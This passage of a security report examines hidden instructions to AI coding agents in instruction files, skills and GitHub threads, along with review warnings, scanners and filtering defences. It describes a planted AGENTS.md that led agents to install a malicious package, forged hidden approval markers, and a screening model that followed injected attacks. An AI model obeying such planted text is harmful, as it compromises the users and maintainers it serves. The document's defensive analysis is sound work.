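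An attack through an instruction file can also succeed without hidden text. In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported a planted AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). The file told a coding agent to install a known malicious package, and Forever stopped the agent before any of its code ran. Forever could not determine how the file got there. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026), the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and presented the installation as a routine step near the end. In Forever's own tests with the same trick, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts.

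Whoever wrote that file had little need for invisible characters, because people rarely read downloaded files closely and an installation step is normal in an AGENTS.md. Hiding text helps an attacker most when a careful person is going to read the file, as in a pull request to a well-run project. If most instruction files aren't read that carefully, plain text may remain the more common method, and finding few hidden characters would then be poor evidence that instruction files are safe.

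### When friendly hidden text weakens review

Most hidden text for agents is well meant, and some of it protects human review. The OpenHands notice is meant to ensure that a person, not an agent, vouches for the testing. Hiding text in comments also keeps a page readable, since people would struggle to follow a thread in which agents visibly claimed and released every task. Anyone can still read the hidden text by opening the source.

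Other uses leave the reviewer with less information than the agent. About 11% of the text that steers an agent's writing consists of plans that the author deliberately hides from human reviewers. In pandas-stubs, a project that supplies type information for the data library pandas, one pull request contained a plan for AI agents, labelled "invisible to human reviewers", that told the agent to split the work into five smaller pull requests. The plan was sensible, but a maintainer who read only the page would not have seen it, and so could not have checked whether it contained a mistake or whether the agent had misread it.

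Nakibly and Babo argue that such plans make it seem normal for a person and an agent to review different documents. This is plausible, but the study did not test how reviewers behave. A maintainer who sees harmless comments in every pull request has no reason to open the next one. Harmless text can also resemble an attack, because both give a model instructions. In the study's screening, the classifier mistook 101 coordination markers for attacks, and a hurried maintainer could mistake an attack for a coordination marker.

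Markers that record a decision carry a more direct risk. Ten projects used 47 hidden markers to record that someone had approved a change, that it was ready to merge, or that it had bypassed a check. These markers are plain text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can type the same words. A script that acts on a marker without checking who posted it would accept a stranger's approval. A human reviewer might not notice, because neither the real approval nor the forged one appears on the page.

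Nakibly and Babo did not audit the code that reads the markers, so it is unknown whether any of the ten projects can be fooled this way. Some of that code may well check who wrote a marker. They found no attack that copied a project's real marker. In the closest case, someone hid a note in a Microsoft repository, using an invented format. The author claimed that the issue had already been reviewed and ordered the project's agent to let it through.

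Nakibly and Babo recommend using a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a pull request label, for anything that grants permission. For other markers, they recommend that the software check the author's account, which works for comments because GitHub records who posted each one. In an instruction file, the agent receives one continuous text with no author attached to any line, and a copied skill may arrive without the history showing who added what. A project whose agents obey hidden notes in comments should therefore be careful about having them do the same in instruction files.

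## What do code hosts and editors show the reviewer?

Whether a reviewer can see hidden text depends on where they open the file. Since 2021, several code hosts and editors have added warnings about unusual Unicode characters. An HTML comment in ordinary letters does not trigger these warnings, and it is often unclear which characters and pages the warnings cover.

### From bidirectional text to hidden text

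The first warnings were a response to *Trojan Source*, which showed that bidirectional controls can make code look different from what a compiler reads. On 31 October 2021, in *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text*, GitHub announced a warning for any file containing such text. It advised reviewers to open the file in an editor that displays the characters, such as Visual Studio Code, and check that the characters were necessary and did not disguise anything. Developers who used them intentionally could ignore the warning.

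Atlassian also highlights bidirectional characters in its products, including the code host Bitbucket, with a message that they "could be used to obscure malicious code". *Add warnings when displaying code with bidirectional Unicode text* (Gerbet, 2021) lists the pages that needed a warning in the code host Tuleap, including the page that displays a file and the diff in a pull request, which compares the old and new lines. A host has to add the warning to each of these pages, because maintainers often approve a change after reading only the diff.

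The warning GitHub announced in 2021 covered only bidirectional text. Altfield points out that it did not appear for lookalike letters. In March 2025, Karliner's hidden instructions were still invisible during pull request approval on GitHub.

GitHub's warning of 1 May 2025 covers hidden Unicode text more generally. GitHub said this text can cause code to be interpreted differently from how it appears, "especially by AI", and cited Pillar's Rules File Backdoor. It gave reviewers almost the same advice as in 2021: open the file in an editor such as Visual Studio Code and check that the characters are necessary.

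GitHub did not list the characters that trigger the new warning. Tag characters probably do, because the announcement links to an article about hiding text with them. It is less clear whether zero-width characters and variation selectors do. If all of them did, a family emoji would trigger the warning, because it contains zero-width joiners.

The announcement also refers only to "a file's contents" on github.com. That should include the page for a single file, but GitHub did not say whether the warning appears above a rendered Markdown page or in a diff. A maintainer who sees no warning in a diff therefore can't assume the change has no hidden characters.

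### The editor that GitHub recommends

Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, began showing markers for bidirectional controls by default in *October 2021 (version 1.62)* (2021). A month later, *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021) added highlighting for uncommon invisible characters and for characters that a reader could mistake for basic Latin ones.

The November release notes also include an exception: "Markdown documents are not highlighted by default." This affects instruction files because AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and SKILL.md are all Markdown. With these defaults, a maintainer could see GitHub's warning on an AGENTS.md file, open the file in Visual Studio Code as advised, and find nothing marked. They would naturally conclude that the warning was a false alarm.

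The exception dates from 2021 and may no longer apply. A reviewer can check the current defaults by running the command "Preferences: Open Default Settings (JSON)", given in Visual Studio Code's *Default settings reference*, and searching for "unicodeHighlight". The reviewer can also change these settings for Markdown files alone. Bidirectional controls have a separate setting, and the October notes mention no exception for Markdown, so the editor should mark those controls in an instruction file even if it leaves tag characters unmarked.

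For reviewing code in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft recommends Restricted Mode, which applies to folders the user has not marked as trusted. In this mode, the editor highlights every character outside basic ASCII. Microsoft's *Interface IUnicodeHighlightOptions* defines basic ASCII as the code points from the space to the tilde, plus tabs and line breaks, which covers unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation. In an English instruction file, the editor would highlight all four kinds of invisible character and every Cyrillic lookalike, but also harmless curly quotation marks and emoji. In a Persian file, it would highlight nearly every word. The release notes do not state whether Restricted Mode overrides the exception for Markdown.

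None of these settings flags an HTML comment. One option applies to comments, but it only controls whether the editor highlights unusual characters inside them. A reviewer can still read the comment in the ordinary text view. However, version 1.63 also let users choose to open every Markdown file as a rendered preview, which normally hides comments.

### Diffs, terminals and previews

A diff usually compares source text, so a new HTML comment appears as an added line. It can also mark a line as changed when the old and new versions look identical, although this may not help the reviewer much.

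*Detecting malicious unicode* (2025) describes a large cleanup of scripts in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. James Fuller, one of the project's own contributors, submitted the cleanup with a lookalike for one letter of a web address. No reviewer commented on the lookalike, and no automated check caught it. In a reconstruction of a similar case, GitHub's diff marked the change, but the old and new letters looked the same. In a real attack, a reviewer could have attributed the mark to a genuine fix on the same line. Gitea, another code host, displayed a warning about the character in a comparable example. GitHub told the curl project that it was working on a fix.

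This single incident involved a visible letter, and GitHub had shown no warning about it. It is evidence that experienced reviewers can miss a change that a diff marks, but it does not show how they would respond to an explicit warning.

Developers also read diffs in a terminal, and some projects exchange changes by email. Leroy and Davis warn in *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) that these tools often display code as plain text without accounting for its structure, so they can't be expected to correct text that appears in a misleading order. These tools show HTML comments, but Li and colleagues found in their display test that many invisible characters don't appear.

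Terminal text editors can show some invisible characters and hide others. *Add mitigations for attacks that use unicode steganography* (Rezende, 2026) reported in March that Vim displayed nothing for variation selectors but showed an invisible Mongolian character as its code point in angle brackets. Rezende asked for Vim to warn users whenever such characters enter a document and to show them all as code points by default. Another participant urged caution because variation selectors have legitimate uses. A third explained that Vim treats these selectors as zero-width before it draws anything, so a better font would not reveal them, and suggested an optional setting. The participants were still discussing the change in early April.

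A preview or approval dialog before installation may be the last chance to review a skill. Wang and colleagues write that user interfaces often show a rendered view of a skill, which omits HTML comments. A preview of the source would show the comments, but it would still need a way to reveal invisible characters. Users can check whether a preview shows comments by adding a harmless one, such as a review date, to their own skill and opening it in the preview.

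The table compares these views. "Not specified" means that GitHub's announcements do not settle the question.

| Where the reviewer reads the file | HTML comments | Invisible characters | Bidirectional controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, rendered page | Omitted | Usually nothing; warning not specified | Can change the order; warning not specified |
| GitHub, source of a file | Shown | Warning since May 2025; characters not listed | Warning since October 2021 |
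| GitHub, diff | Shown | Line marked as changed; warning not specified | Line marked as changed; warning not specified |
| Visual Studio Code, text view | Shown | Highlighted, but not in Markdown under the 2021 defaults | Marked by default since October 2021 |
| Terminal | Shown | Usually nothing; Vim shows a few as code points | Depends on the program |
| Skill preview or approval dialog | Omitted if the dialog renders Markdown | Depends on the product | Depends on the product |

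### What the Unicode Consortium asks of editors

Unicode Technical Standard #55, by Leroy and Davis, is the Unicode Consortium's guidance for people who design programming languages, editors and review tools. It starts from the idea that a reader should be able to recognize important properties of the stored text by looking at the screen. A program can conform to the main Unicode Standard without following this guidance.

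To avoid displaying code in a misleading order, an editor should divide each line into units such as names, strings and comments, keep these units in a fixed order, and apply the rules for right-to-left text separately inside each one. A control character in a comment then cannot move the comment's words into the surrounding code. According to Leroy and Davis, Visual Studio Code has done this since version 1.66, with a small difference in how it treats comments. The method offers less protection in an instruction file because a paragraph of prose has few such boundaries, so a control character could still rearrange the words within a sentence.

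The standard also recommends that editors offer an option to show default ignorable characters. The characters should keep their normal effect when the option is on, because removing it could make the text misleading. The marks that show them should be unobtrusive, and preferably absent where a joiner or variation selector has the visible effect a reader would expect. For example, a non-joiner between two English letters would get a thin vertical bar, while one that keeps two Persian letters apart would ideally get no mark. Freytag and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2026 between misplaced characters and useful ones. But the recommendation is only for an option, so an editor can follow it and still leave the marks off by default.

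Leroy and Davis advise against highlighting individual lookalike letters, because this causes too many false alarms in non-Latin scripts. People who write in those scripts would turn the warnings off, although they are the most likely to mix up letters by accident. Visual Studio Code does highlight such letters, but it reduces false alarms by exempting characters common in the user's language.

Instead, Leroy and Davis recommend comparing whole names and warning when two different names in a program look alike. This works for code, where a function's name usually appears at least twice. But an instruction file might mention a package only once, and the genuine name might not appear anywhere in the project. A tool would then need to compare the name with an outside list of packages.

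Leroy and Davis also oppose a ban on bidirectional controls because writers of Arabic and Hebrew need them. They suggest a warning when a control's effect extends beyond the unit that contains it.

### What a warning can tell a reviewer

A warning shows that a file contains unusual characters, but the reviewer still has to find out what they mean. GitHub's instructions leave this to the reviewer. If an editor draws a box around each tag character, the reviewer can see where the message is but needs another tool to read it. To interpret a non-joiner in a Persian sentence, the reviewer needs to know Persian spelling.

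A vague warning can still be useful. The curl post's author wanted more detail than Gitea gave, but thought its warning was clear enough to make a reviewer inspect the change manually before accepting it. If an instruction file is in English, a maintainer could reasonably ask the contributor to remove any flagged character that has no obvious purpose.

False alarms make such inspections harder to keep up. In *ℹ causes invisible Unicode characters*, a Gitea user reported that an ordinary information emoji on a wiki page triggered warnings about invisible and confusable characters. Halonen (2024) advised users of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to turn off one of Visual Studio Code's highlighting options because it put orange boxes around common mathematical symbols. Lean's developers already disable the option for Lean files. In both cases, the flagged characters were unusual,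 but the text was ordinary and showed no sign of an attack.

Nakibly and Babo counted 1,777 READMEs with invisible Unicode, and only one hid a message for agents. If a host had put the same banner on all of them, maintainers would soon have learned to dismiss it. A banner for HTML comments would have had a similar problem, since only about one in 850 of the READMEs with comments used them to address AI agents. Opening the source is a better remedy for comments than another warning, because the reviewer can read them directly.

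The wording of a warning could also make it easier to dismiss. Gitea tells users that they can safely ignore its warning if they think the characters are intentional, and GitHub gave similar advice in 2021. But a maintainer reviewing a stranger's file usually doesn't know whether the characters are intentional, and an attacker's characters would be. It would be more useful for the maintainer to check whether the visible text needs them.

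Neither GitHub nor Visual Studio Code reported testing these features with reviewers when announcing them, so it is unclear how often people notice the warnings, follow the advice to open another editor, or reject a change as a result. A useful study would give maintainers the same pull request with and without a warning, and include harmless emoji and Persian text to measure how many legitimate changes they reject.

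## How well do scanners find hidden instructions?

A display warning helps only if the reviewer opens the file in a program that has one. A scanner can check every file automatically, for example whenever someone proposes a change, and report anything suspicious. It can search for suspicious phrases, search for any concealed text, regardless of its content, or use a language model to assess what the text means. Many scanners combine these methods.

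Two measures describe the results. Precision is the share of a scanner's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it finds. A scanner that flagged every file would have perfect recall, but its alarms would be useless.

### Searching for phrases

A phrase scanner checks text for a list of phrases that attackers often use. Nakibly and Babo tried this before they built their own tool, ipi-scan. They started from common patterns, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and varied the verbs and targets until they had 3,721 phrases. They then searched a month of GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for them, excluding the output of AI review tools and anything a repository's owner had written.

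The search produced 123 candidates, of which 116 were false positives. Of these, 53 were ordinary English phrases such as "new instructions", 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 were tests of software that detects or cleans up injections. The rest included checklists, games and notices against AI. The precision was therefore at most 7 in 123, or 5.7%.

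One person could read the 116 false alarms from a month of activity across GitHub in a day. Missed attacks are a bigger problem, because a phrase list cannot match an attack that uses different words or a language the list does not cover. Leaving out text by repository owners would also have excluded the eleven bait issues, which one account posted in its own repositories that month.

Phrase searches would probably do worse on instruction files, which consist largely of legitimate orders to an agent, such as "Always run the tests" in an AGENTS.md file. Phrase searches also don't distinguish hidden sentences from visible ones.

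### Searching for concealment

ipi-scan searches for text that GitHub does not display. In issues, pull requests and comments, it reads the raw text, skips code blocks, where nothing is hidden, and extracts every HTML comment. It then discards the routine markers of known bots and apps. In READMEs it also looks for invisible characters, styling that hides elements, and white text in formulas. None of these steps uses a language model. At about 4,300 items per second on a laptop-class computer, all 142.7 million items would take a little over nine hours.

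This method works for any wording in any language, but it ignores meaning. It left 4,902,477 items, few of them meant for AI agents. One person spending ten seconds on each would need almost seven working years to read them.

### Asking a model what the text means

Nakibly and Babo therefore gave the hidden text to two language models. GPT-5.6 Luna screened every item, using its title, hidden text, type and a rough description of its author, such as repository owner or trusted tool. They instructed the model to flag an item when unsure, and it flagged 34,448.

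GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model, re-examined those items. It was also given Luna's verdict and the repository's name, which can reveal that a repository is a security lab. Its prompt listed common false positives, such as documentation that quotes an attack. Terra kept 13,141 items and sorted them into attacks, defensive notices and text that steers what an agent writes.

A classifier of this kind has to read text that may contain an attack, and Luna was the only model that followed any of the 43 attacks in the replay. To protect both models, Nakibly and Babo put the hidden text between markers that identified it as data, deleted any imitation of those markers from the text, and told the models never to follow it. They put trusted information, such as the author's role, outside the markers. This lowers the risk but does not remove it, because a model still receives everything in one stream.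 The models only returned a classification, so a successful attack would most likely have produced a wrong label. Items labeled "harmless" were dropped from the study.

| Step | Items left | Share that manual review confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Search for concealed text | 4,902,477 | 0.05% |
| Screening by Luna | 34,448 | 6.6% |
| Second judgement by Terra | 13,141 | 17.4% |
| Removal of template text | 5,251 | 43.4% |
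| Manual review | 2,281 | |

The last column shows the precision a user would have had by stopping at that step. Even after two models and a template check, more than half of the remaining items were not findings. But a maintainer might also want to see some of the discarded items, including 526 markers that only ordinary software reads, 502 for which the reviewers found no reader, 30 attacks on automated builds without an AI agent, and 11 declared security tests. Counting these as correct alarms raises the precision after the template check from 43% to 64%.

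The "attack" label was much less reliable. Terra labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, and the reviewers confirmed 32 of those, or 3%. Another 830 were not findings at all, and most of the rest were coordination markers or text that steers what an agent writes. Terra also labelled 11 of the 43 real attacks as steering, so a maintainer who looked only at items labelled as attacks would have missed about a quarter of the real attacks.

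That 3% is partly due to how rare attacks are. The 987 wrong attack labels are a low error rate, about one for every 5,000 items with hidden text. But only one item in 114,000 contained a real attack, so wrong labels outnumbered right ones by 31 to 1.

Nakibly and Babo used a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to judge hidden text in READMEs from new repositories, and 424 of the 459 passages it flagged were still false positives. A model also has to be able to read the text it judges, so the researchers decoded the invisible Unicode in the popular READMEs by hand. Otherwise, they would have missed the one message for agents that they found there.

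### Why nobody knows what the pipeline missed

The manual review covered only items that both models had kept, so it could correct false alarms but not recover genuine findings the models had rejected. Recall is therefore unknown, and measuring it would take a lot of work. If Luna had missed as many genuine findings as the study reported (2,281), recall would be at most 50%, but the missed findings would make up only about one in 2,100 of the almost 4.9 million rejected items. A reviewer would have to read about 6,400 randomly chosen rejects to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

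An easier test is to plant known examples and count how many the scanner finds. Many tests of skill scanners work this way, but their results apply only to examples like the planted ones.

### Whose text is it?

Of the 13,141 items that Terra kept, 7,890 (60%) consisted entirely of text from a project's own templates. Such text appears under the name of whoever opened the issue or pull request. Terra may have correctly identified the text as addressed to an AI agent, but it would have been wrong to blame the contributor or to count the same sentence hundreds of times.

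Nakibly and Babo traced the text by fetching every version of each project's templates since August 2025 and comparing them with the hidden passages. A passage counted as template text if the two were the same apart from case, punctuation and spacing, if one contained the other and was no more than twice as long, or if they shared at least 85% of their distinct words. They did not discard text just because it appeared many times, since an attacker can also post the same text repeatedly.

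Reviewers still found 50 items in which an outside contributor had posted a project's template text and the comparison had not removed it. In 18 of them, the template text appeared beside other hidden text. In the other 32, the comparison found no matching template, for example because the project kept its template somewhere unusual.

Tools write blocks into instruction files, and developers copy whole skills from one another. A scanner that reports the account behind the latest commit may therefore identify the person who copied a folder rather than the person who wrote its contents.

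### Checks for invisible characters

Invisible characters are easier to detect, because a scanner can compare code points with a list. Rehberger published a simple scanner of this kind together with the altered skill. According to Embrace The Red, the tool reports zero-width characters and variation selectors wherever they occur, and decodes consecutive tag characters into readable text. It gives a high or critical rating to a run of more than ten tag characters or a file with more than 100 scattered invisible characters. Rehberger advises users to look at these ratings first, since a few scattered characters usually come from emoji.

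The England flag emoji shows why the length of a run of tag characters is a useful signal. Each flag contains only six tag characters, which is below the limit for a run. But seventeen flags in a list of football results contain 102, so if the tool includes them in its total, it gives a harmless file a high rating.

A program can tell flag emoji from hidden text more reliably by checking whether a run of tag characters forms a valid flag than by checking the run's length. It could then accept any number of English flags and report every other tag character, however few there are.

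The marketplace of Claude Code plugins that Longshore scanned has a stricter check. It already had a schema validator, a program that confirms that each file has the required fields and that their values are of the right kind. The validator worked on the parsed structure of a file. If a skill needed a description and had one, the file passed, whichever characters the description contained. In May 2026, Longshore added a 317-line program that examines the characters themselves and sorts what it finds into three levels:

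| Level | What the check looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker | Tag characters and bidirectional controls | The proposed change fails |
| Major | Zero-width and some other invisible characters | A warning, or a failure in strict mode |
| Minor | Lookalike letters in web addresses, installation commands and code-block labels | A warning |

Limiting the search for lookalikes makes sense because people copy and run installation commands, while a Greek letter in a mathematical explanation is normal. The program's report also replaces each invisible character with its code point and gives the line and column, so a reviewer can see what the program found. A general warning banner does not show this.

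Longshore justifies the top level by saying that tag characters have no legitimate use in a skill file. But the emoji for the flag of England uses them, and a skill written in Arabic or Hebrew might need a bidirectional control. The check would reject both. The marketplace's files contained neither kind of character, so the strict rule has not wrongly rejected any of them so far. This also means the scan didn't test whether the program catches real attacks. Longshore tested that separately, with six small files made for the purpose.

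### How often skill scanners flag harmless files

Most commercial and academic scanners for skills look for all kinds of malicious behaviour, including password theft and dangerous commands in plain view. Their published error rates indicate how far a maintainer can trust an alarm, but do not measure the detection of hidden text separately.

A scanner's detection and false-alarm rates depend heavily on what counts as an alarm. In *SkillGate*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source scanner from Cisco on 1,500 real benign skills and 150 malicious ones made for testing. When they counted every notice, the scanner flagged 86.5% of the benign skills and 82.0% of the malicious ones, which is slightly worse than guessing. When they counted only findings of medium severity or higher, it flagged 17.4% of the benign skills and 47.3% of the malicious ones. When they counted only high and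 critical findings, false alarms fell to 1.3%, but the scanner found only 6.7% of the malicious skills.

Two other studies tested the same scanner. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) counted any alert as an alarm, while *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted only high and critical findings. *MaliciousSkillBench* tested it and the scanners SkillFortify and SkillSpector on 545 benign and 839 malicious skills.

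| Study | Scanner | Benign skills flagged | Malicious skills found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | ClawVet | 50.4% | 89.3% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco, any alert | 55% | 91% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco with a small language model | 67% | 85% |
| Wang and colleagues | Cisco, high and critical only | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | SkillFortify | 49.9% | 25.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | SkillSpector without its language model | 0.55% | 0% |

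No scanner in the table has both high recall and few false alarms. The comparisons are not entirely neutral, since Yang and Truong-Le each present a competing tool, although Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave ClawVet its best possible result. Wang and colleagues compared the scanners only with simple text classifiers, but they tested them on just the main instruction text, without the scripts that come with many skills, so the scanners may do better on complete folders.

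Scanners can score far better in their developers' own tests. *MaliciousSkillBench* found that SkillFortify flagged half of the benign skills. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), which introduced SkillFortify, reports no false alarms on 270 benign skills and a recall of 92.6%. Those 270 skills were artificial, and the paper acknowledges that real ones, which often run programs and use the network, would be a harder test.

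Published tests have also found that malicious skills can evade such scanners.

### Does a language model make a better judge?

A language model can improve a scanner's results if the rest of the scanner uses it well. Like ipi-scan, Yang and colleagues' tool SkillGate uses a lightweight search to select text for a model to judge. Its 530 patterns alone flagged 27.1% of the benign skills and found 90.0% of the malicious ones. When GPT-5.4 mini judged the matching passages, false alarms fell to 1.1% and recall to 76.9%. The model removed 389 false alarms but also cleared 20 attacks that the patterns had flagged. The complete tool missed some attacks that used zero-width characters. Cisco's scanner, using the same model, had a recall of only 18.0%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the way it combines the model's verdict with its own severity ratings.

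Models often lack the evidence to decide whether a skill is malicious. In *SkillSentry* (2026), scanners based on models or agents flagged between 42.9% and 53.7% of benign skills in one collection. Many benign skills need powerful permissions, and a skill's text alone may not show whether it misuses them. In tests by Truong-Le and colleagues, a system built around a large model flagged 21 of 60 benign skills when it had only their content. When it also had records of an agent trying the skill in a closed test environment, it flagged five, and its recall rose from 68% to 79%.

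Checking a skill against the rest of its repository can also help show whether a scanner's warning is justified. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five agreed on only 33. The researchers then took 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 classifier had flagged, and checked whether each skill matched its repository's documentation and code. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

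That suggests most of the alarms were false, but 0.52% is not a reliable measure of how many skills are malicious. Two researchers inspected 18 of the repositories and judged all of them benign, but by the earlier formula for zero successes, the true malicious rate could still be as high as 15%. A skill's match with its project is also better evidence about the skill's overall purpose than about a single hidden line.

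Maintainers of honest skills have to deal with the false alarms. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, mentions a scan report with 988 findings. Three of the scanner's rules repeatedly flagged skills for stealing data because they read their own access keys and contacted their own services, as intended. However, one finding under another rule with a similar name was genuine, and the maintainers fixed the problem. They ask readers to check each finding against the skill before acting on it.

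How much such an alarm is worth also depends on how common malicious skills are. If a share *p* of skills is malicious, and a scanner has recall *r* and flags a share *f* of the benign ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

*SkillScreen* (2026) reports that its detector finds 99% of malicious skills and flags about 21% of benign ones. It calculates that 34% of the detector's alarms are correct if one skill in ten is malicious, and 4.5% if one in a hundred is. Snyk's study confirmed 1.9% of its skills as malicious, and at that rate about 8% of the alarms would be correct. *SkillScreen* therefore describes the detector as a way to decide what to examine first.

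### What an automatic check can settle

A program can determine whether a file contains unexpected invisible characters by comparing every code point with a list of those the project allows. The curl project, for example, now has an automatic job that validates every character sequence in its repository, according to daniel.haxx.se. Someone still has to write the list, and a project with Persian documentation has to allow the zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character used in Persian spelling. Once the list exists, the check needs no judgement about what a text means or who wrote it.

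A program can find HTML comments just as reliably, but it cannot determine their purpose. For example, the comment "Keep the examples short" in an AGENTS.md file could be advice to people who edit the file or a rule for the agent. To decide such cases on GitHub, Nakibly and Babo looked for evidence outside the comment. They searched each project's code and agent prompts for whatever read the marker, and checked the author's role in the project. They did not always find the evidence they needed.

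The writer's intention matters less in an instruction file, because an agent that receives the comment may follow it whatever the writer intended. Who added the comment still matters, but the repository's history may not show that for a copied skill.

A single project can avoid most of this difficulty. Nakibly and Babo needed models because they had 4.9 million items to sort, but a change to one instruction file will rarely contain more than a few comments. A check could copy the full text of each new comment into the visible discussion of the pull request, where a maintainer who knows what the project's agents are supposed to do can read it.

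## What happens when hidden text is removed before the model reads the file?

When a scanner raises an alarm, someone has to decide what to do about it. Agent software can avoid that decision by stripping hidden text, which means deleting it from the copy the model receives and leaving the file unchanged. When Nakibly and Babo removed the comments from 43 real attacks, no model complied with any of the attacks. But stripping can also delete text that people need, and it works only on the routes to the model where a developer has added stripping.

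### Normalization is not stripping

Unicode normalization converts different ways of storing the same text to one standard form, and it isn't designed to remove hidden characters. A file can store é, for example, as a single code point or as an e followed by a separate accent. The two look identical, but a program that compares code points will treat them as different. The Unicode Consortium says that programs should always compare such strings as equal, which is easy once both have been normalized.

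Two of Unicode's four normalization forms, NFC and NFKC, produce combined characters such as the single é. NFC splits each character into its parts and then rejoins them wherever Unicode has a combined character. NFKC does the same but also replaces special forms of a character with the ordinary one, so a superscript digit becomes a plain digit. This can change the meaning of a text. For example, a rule that limits a log file to 10⁶ lines would reach the model as a limit of 106 lines. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC loses information and considers it most appropriate for restricted uses such as identifiers, the names in a program.

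Neither form removes zero-width characters, tag characters, variation selectors, bidirectional controls or HTML comments, and neither turns a Cyrillic lookalike into a Latin letter. A fully normalized file can therefore still contain a complete hidden message. The Unicode Standard defines a related operation, NFKC_Casefold, that deletes default ignorable characters but also converts capitals to lowercase, which is useful for comparing identifiers but would damage an instruction file.

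### One line through four filters

Suppose an AGENTS.md file has a line of sample text for a project's translated pages, made up of the flag of England, the Persian verb *mi-ravam* ("I go") and a family emoji. With a label in place of each character, the file stores them like this:

```text
Flag:    [black flag] [tag g] [tag b] [tag e] [tag n] [tag g] [end tag]
Verb:    [meem] [yeh] [non-joiner] [reh] [waw] [meem]
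Family:  [man] [joiner] [woman] [joiner] [girl]
```

Nine of these 18 characters are invisible, and all nine serve a legitimate purpose. The table shows what four filters would do to them, with 10⁶ added for comparison. "Blanket removal" deletes every default ignorable character. The last column shows the effect of the filter in GitHub's MCP server, which passes content from GitHub to agents through the Model Context Protocol. The list of characters it removes comes from a copy of the server's code on Glama, a directory of MCP servers.

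| Text | NFC | NFKC | Blanket removal | GitHub's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag of England | Unchanged | Unchanged | A plain black flag | A plain black flag |
| *mi-ravam* | Unchanged | Unchanged | Prefix and stem run together | Prefix and stem run together |
| Family emoji | Unchanged | Unchanged | A man, a woman and a girl, drawn separately | Unchanged |
| 10⁶ | Unchanged | 106 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
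| Invisible characters left | 9 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

A Persian reader would probably still recognize the verb, but the flag would no longer identify England, because only the tag characters did that. A model that receives the cleaned line might copy it onto a web page, which would then show a misspelled verb and a black flag. The maintainer would open AGENTS.md to find the cause and see nothing wrong, because the defence changed only the text the model received.

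GitHub's list leaves out the zero-width joiner, so the family emoji survives. Graves recommends a similarly narrow filter that removes tag characters and suspicious sequences of zero-width characters instead of whole categories. Such a filter could spare more ordinary text by considering context. A message in the zero-width code that Graves tested is a long run of zero-width characters, while Persian spelling uses a single zero-width non-joiner between two letters.

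Some filters replace characters instead of deleting them. LangChain's *sanitize control chars* documents a function for untrusted text such as error messages, the contents of configuration files and tool output. The function deletes invisible and bidirectional characters that are on a list of dangerous characters, then replaces every remaining control or format character with a space. The non-joiner is a format character, so the function would either delete it, which runs the Persian verb together, or replace it with a space, which splits the verb into two words. That hardly matters in an error message, but it could matter in a file that tells an agent how to write Persian.

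### Claude Code can receive two versions of one file

When Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md file, it removes block-level HTML comments, meaning those that stand apart from any paragraph. Anthropic presents this as a way for maintainers to leave each other notes without taking up the model's context. Claude Code keeps comments inside code blocks, and GitHub's rendered page displays them too, so both the model and a visitor to the page get those comments.

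If the earlier two-line example were a CLAUDE.md file, the model would start the session with only the rule about running tests, the same 32 characters that a visitor sees. If the user then asked Claude to update the file, Claude would open it with its Read tool, which leaves comments in place, and the model would receive all 73 characters, including the hidden review date.

Leaving the comments in when the agent opens the file with a tool is sensible, because an agent that cannot see the review date might accidentally delete it while editing. But a comment that was removed at loading can then still reach the model. It would arrive as tool output, which probably gives it less influence than a line the model received as an instruction.

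Removing comments can also surprise an honest maintainer who puts a real rule in one, perhaps to keep the page tidy. Claude will not see the rule, but an agent that doesn't remove comments may follow it. Two agents in one project would then work under different rules, and nothing in the file would explain why. Anthropic's description of this step mentions only comments, so it may not remove invisible characters.

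### What GitHub removes, and where

In November 2025, GitHub made it a principle that all context given to its agents should be visible. Software can follow this principle either by showing the user everything the model receives or by removing text the user would not see before it reaches the model. GitHub's filters remove the text.

In *Invisible character filtering*, a request made earlier that year for such a filter in the MCP server, the developer SamMorrowDrums explained that the filter "doesn't prevent such attacks" but would make them visible to the user. If an agent proposes a strange command, a user who can read everything the model received has a chance of finding the cause. This helps only if someone is watching. For agents that run without supervision, SamMorrowDrums advised treating everything that comes through such a server as potentially hostile.

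The request also said that the filter should use simple, reliable text processing without a language model, leave doubtful text in place, and be on by default, with a switch for security researchers to turn it off. Such a filter doesn't have to judge what a text means, so it avoids the errors that language models made when they sorted hidden text for Nakibly and Babo.

GitHub (2025) announced in December that its MCP server now removes invisible characters and unsafe HTML from the text of issues and pull requests by default. The server also cleans the opening line of code blocks. In Markdown, that line can hold a language name such as "python", which the rendered page uses to colour the code but does not display. The code on Glama keeps a short one-word label and deletes anything longer. A project that writes a file name after the language name therefore loses both, which is a minor drawback.

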